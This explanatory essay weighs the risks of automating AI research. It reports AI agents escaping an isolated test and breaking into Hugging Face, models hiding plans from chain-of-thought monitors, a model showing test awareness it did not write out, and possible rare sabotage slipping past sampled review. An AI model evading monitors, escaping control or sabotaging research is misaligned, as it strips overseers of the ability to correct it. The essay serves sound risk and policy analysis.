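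Chan and colleagues also worry that people could lose oversight of the research. As AI takes over more of the work, people have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with goals its developers don't want could pass those goals on to its successors, so that one failure affects every later model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

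Automated researchers could also produce more work than people can oversee. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 of them each producing 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion a day in total. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, this fraction would shrink a hundredfold in four years.

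Reading a random sample of the agents' reports would reveal common sabotage but probably miss rare sabotage. If 1% of the reports contained sabotage, a reviewer who checked 500 at random would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one bad report, but the chance would fall to 0.05% if only one report in a million contained it. To find rare sabotage, people would have to trust other AI systems to choose which reports they read. Lermen also notes that people stop double-checking automated systems that are usually right.

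The remaining concern is that power could become concentrated. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink the others. Ord expects faster progress to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a three-month lead makes the leader's algorithms about 1.3 times as efficient as the rival's. If progress were ten times as fast, the same lead would make them about 16 times as efficient. A state might turn such a lead into a decisive military advantage, and rivals who expected this might threaten or attack it first. Within a country, a government that had automated its administration would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or keep power.

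Chan and colleagues stress that all of this is uncertain. Even superhuman AI might not transform technology quickly, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. But those delays would hold back the benefits for science more than some of the dangers, so applying AI to AI research could bring serious dangers years before it brings many cures. A new drug has to go through trials, whereas a cyberattack or an AI system's escape from its developer's control doesn't.

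According to Lermen, 20 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers were not a random sample.

### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, comes close to rejecting the fifth premise in *An Alien Mind* (2026), at least for research at full speed. He writes that internal results give him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He also writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared safety standards.

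Pachocki has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, and a call to slow down is not obviously in his employer's interest. But the essay doesn't include the internal results, so readers can't check his expectation against them.

Much of Pachocki's concern is about monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI looks for signs of bad intentions in this "chain of thought". The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, because a model trained that way might learn to hide its plans. Pachocki says the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down.

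Lermen gives an example of how much a model's written output can leave out. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of its Mythos model during tests and found signs of test awareness in 29% of transcripts, but this awareness appeared in the model's written output in only about 1%. Such a model might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Automated research could make the problem worse, because an agent seeking efficiency might adopt a design that reasons without words.

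Pachocki nevertheless wants OpenAI to concentrate on self-improvement. He says mathematics research gets lower priority at OpenAI because self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. He believes this focus is the only way to stay at the frontier, but adds that he isn't saying the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research. A company could reasonably hold both positions if it expects its competitors to continue whatever it does.

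He considers defence the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. People will need capable, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop other AI agents that cause harm. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular because its answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. It is only partly circular, because defenders who get a better model first can use it to repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. But the need for defence depends on how quickly everyone else is progressing, so defence is a weaker argument against a slowdown that includes everyone. Kahn also reports OpenAI's admission that it does not yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement with aligned systems.

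### AI that is good at biology

Putting the natural sciences first would not avoid all of these dangers, and it could make others arrive sooner. Chan and colleagues warn that models skilled in biology may arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. A model that can help a researcher grow a harmless virus for gene therapy may also help someone who wants to grow a dangerous one. Training on harmless material can also teach dangerous skills. Lermen cites a study in which open models became more capable in dangerous chemistry after researchers trained them on chemistry answers from a leading model with safeguards.

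Sanders (2026), a US senator who wants to pause AI development, wrote in August that AI had been used to create new viruses for the first time. This is a politician's summary, and it doesn't show that someone without training could do the same.

The best public evidence on untrained people comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers let 77 of them use the internet and the leading language models, with the models' biological safety filters turned off, and gave the other 76 only the internet.

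| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The difference in cell culture could also be due to chance, though it was close to the usual threshold for significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they didn't finish.

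The participants' experience helps explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. For one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. A novice may not know enough to spot such mistakes or ask a better question.

The trial was too small to be reassuring. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people completed the core tasks that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and its materials, and nobody had to carry out the whole process. Most importantly, the models date from mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since then. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the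 best models could do.

The trial only measured how much the models helped novices. A trained biologist could catch the models' errors and use the rest of their advice. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but each would be more dangerous as an attacker.

A lack of practical skill limits both the misuse and the benefits of AI. If a novice can't make a virus with a chatbot's help, a small hospital probably can't set up a new kind of cell therapy that way either. Robotic laboratories could remove this obstacle to both, so the companies that run them should start checking customers' identities and orders before the robots become widely available.

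Limiting access to AI for biology is easier than making automated AI research safe. A company can offer its best biology model only to known laboratories. This could preserve most of the scientific benefit while making the model harder for attackers to use. Limiting access doesn't help much with the loss of oversight, since automated AI research happens inside the company, using its most capable models.

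Putting AI research first doesn't avoid the risk of biological misuse either. If the third premise is right and the gains from AI research carry over to the natural sciences, the resulting models will be better at dangerous biology as well as at medicine. The delay could give governments time to stockpile vaccines and protective equipment, but they might not use that time. If the gains don't carry over, the risk of misuse is smaller, but there is also less scientific reason to put AI research first.

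### Automating safety research first

AI companies could put automated researchers to work on safety before using them to make AI more capable. The best evidence that this might work is an April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which agents did much better than two human researchers on an open problem in supervising AI. Automated safety research could help the natural sciences indirectly, by making more capable AI safe enough to use.

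Lermen's main objection is that gains in capability are easier to score than gains in safety. On SWE-bench Verified, an automatically scored bug-fixing test, the best result rose from around 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. It is much harder to score whether a model is honest and will accept correction, especially if the model can detect when it is being tested. Safety researchers also have to decide what a model should do when the people it serves give conflicting instructions, and experiments alone can't settle that.

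This objection still applies despite Anthropic's result, because the agents worked on a problem with a clear score. Suppose only half of safety research has such scores. If AI makes that half ten times as fast and does nothing for the rest, safety research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Capabilities research could speed up much more, because more of it has clear scores. A company could compensate by giving safety research more compute and staff, but only up to a point, because more compute doesn't supply the missing scores.

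Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Pachocki says progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to progress in AI generally. For example, OpenAI could monitor models' reasoning only after it had built models that reason in words. An agent that can design and run good safety experiments can also do much of the work of improving AI. Putting safety research first therefore means restricting what automated researchers may work on, and a company under pressure from competitors could easily relax that restriction.

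Lermen also points out that people can't read all the work of automated safety researchers, so they need trustworthy AI to supervise that work, but such AI is one of the things the research is meant to produce. Companies might get around this in small steps, using a model they understand fairly well to supervise a slightly better one. Larger jumps between models would make that harder, so safety research is more likely to benefit from automation if capabilities don't accelerate too quickly.

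### Narrow scientific tools

Some researchers want AI's scientific benefits without general systems that improve themselves. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that developers should build powerful tools but not systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous all at once. Yoshua Bengio, one of Chan's co-authors, has proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and estimate how likely different answers are, without pursuing goals in the world. It would be safer because it doesn't act, even if it knew about every science.

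AlphaFold 2 shows how much a narrow tool can achieve. It can't break into a computer or design its successor, so losing control of it is not a realistic worry. Misuse is still a realistic worry, because a narrow tool for designing proteins or chemicals could help someone design harmful ones.

Much of science lacks the plentiful data and clear measures of success that narrow tools depend on. A biologist may need help reading papers, planning experiments and working out why they failed, and general models are the obvious tool for all three. A system that only answers questions could do some of this. But another program can easily turn it into an agent by prompting it for the next step and carrying out the answer, so its safety would depend partly on who runs it and how.

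Science would lose a great deal by relying on narrow tools instead of general systems if gains in general AI carry over well to the natural sciences, but little if they carry over badly to laboratory work. Someone who doubts the third premise therefore has a good reason to prefer narrow tools, even if they are not very worried about the risks of general AI.

Narrow tools reduce the risks of automated AI research only if they replace some of that research. A company that builds only chemistry tools can't stop its competitors from automating AI research. Governments could at least make useful tools more attractive to build. Chan and colleagues suggest supporting work such as finding treatments for neglected diseases with tax incentives, grants of compute, prizes and advance commitments to buy the results. These would shift the order of applications without banning anything.

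### Slowing down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Pachocki, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Its signatories say these tools don't exist yet, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

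The heads of the companies went further on September 12, when Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of leading models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis endorsed its direction within nine hours, in separate posts and without signing a common plan. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals would look like an attempt to get favourable regulation.

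Others want stricter limits. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute called for them in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). In 2025, the institute published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed it. A ban on superintelligence would still allow a good deal of automated AI research, whereas Brakel's limits would apply to self-improvement itself.

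Chan and colleagues propose several measures short of a ban, each of which has its own difficulties.

| Measure | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies tell governments how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve and what has gone wrong | Companies may count things differently |
| Outside evaluators | Independent experts test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies | Few people have the skills, and some may want jobs at the companies |
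| Speed limits | Capabilities may rise only by a set amount in a given period | Nobody has a single reliable measure of capability |
| Isolation | Companies run risky tests on networks with no outside connection | Research becomes slower and less convenient |
| Options to pause | Data centres prepare to stop particular AI research jobs | A government could use this power unfairly |

Reporting is the easiest to defend because it would help whichever order turned out to be best, and it would take little extra work, since companies already collect many of the figures. It would also improve the poor estimates of how fast AI progress might accelerate. Outside evaluators have made some progress too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to giving them offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

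A speed limit would do more to reduce the risks but would also delay the benefits. Suppose automation would make AI progress ten times as fast, but governments limited it to three times the current speed. Ten years' worth of progress would take three years and four months instead of one year. If a new treatment then needed another ten years of laboratory work and trials, it would reach patients after about 13 years instead of 11.

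That delay could lead to many deaths. About 145 million people die in 28 months. Even if faster AI would have saved all of them, which is unlikely, the speed limit would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by two percentage points. If faster AI would have saved a tenth of them, a reduction of 0.2 points would be enough. This calculation counts only people alive today and treats all deaths equally. It also assumes that a slower pace makes AI safer, which would be false if the most careful companies slowed down and less careful ones overtook them.

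Amodei accepts that if democratic countries slow down on their own by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. A lead of a few months would not cover a 28-month delay, so a speed limit this strict would need China's agreement. Amodei considers such an agreement harder to reach than a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI or a deal to test models before release. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Inspectors could count missiles, but they may struggle to tell a chip that is improving AI from one that is serving customers.

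The harm from a pause is harder to estimate because the pause may have no clear end. The 2025 letter calls for a ban that would be lifted only after broad scientific agreement, which might take decades. A pause on all leading models would also hold back scientific uses of AI unrelated to self-improvement. A limit on automated AI research would avoid most of this harm in the short term, because scientists could keep using existing models.

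Government control also carries risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except the one it favours. Officials who could stop any AI project, and who had the best models for their own use, would hold much of the concentrated power that the rules were meant to prevent. Zhao, who signed the July statement, also said that bad implementation could make things worse. Courts and legislatures should therefore be able to review these powers, and governments should publish in advance the conditions for using them.

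### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments have done much more to call for controls on AI research than to impose them. In the United States, several states, including California and New York, have passed safety laws for leading AI models. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. The lawmakers behind three of the state laws evidently thought the laws weren't enough. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, they asked AI companies to agree among themselves on a framework for slowing development.

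Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that the Trump administration publicly opposed heavy regulation, but that fears about cyberattacks had led it to intervene twice that summer, over models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Pressure for a slowdown was coming from the companies themselves. In July, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By mid-September, ABC News listed President Trump's opposition as an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown.

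On September 21, leaders of other governments jointly published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which mentions AI systems that had got around safeguards during testing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomes such calls but says the situation urgently needs practical solutions.

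In November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe, useful and widely available. Like the September call, it is a statement of intent, not a law. As of early December, no government appeared to have set a binding limit on how far companies could automate AI research, so the companies were still deciding how much risk to take.
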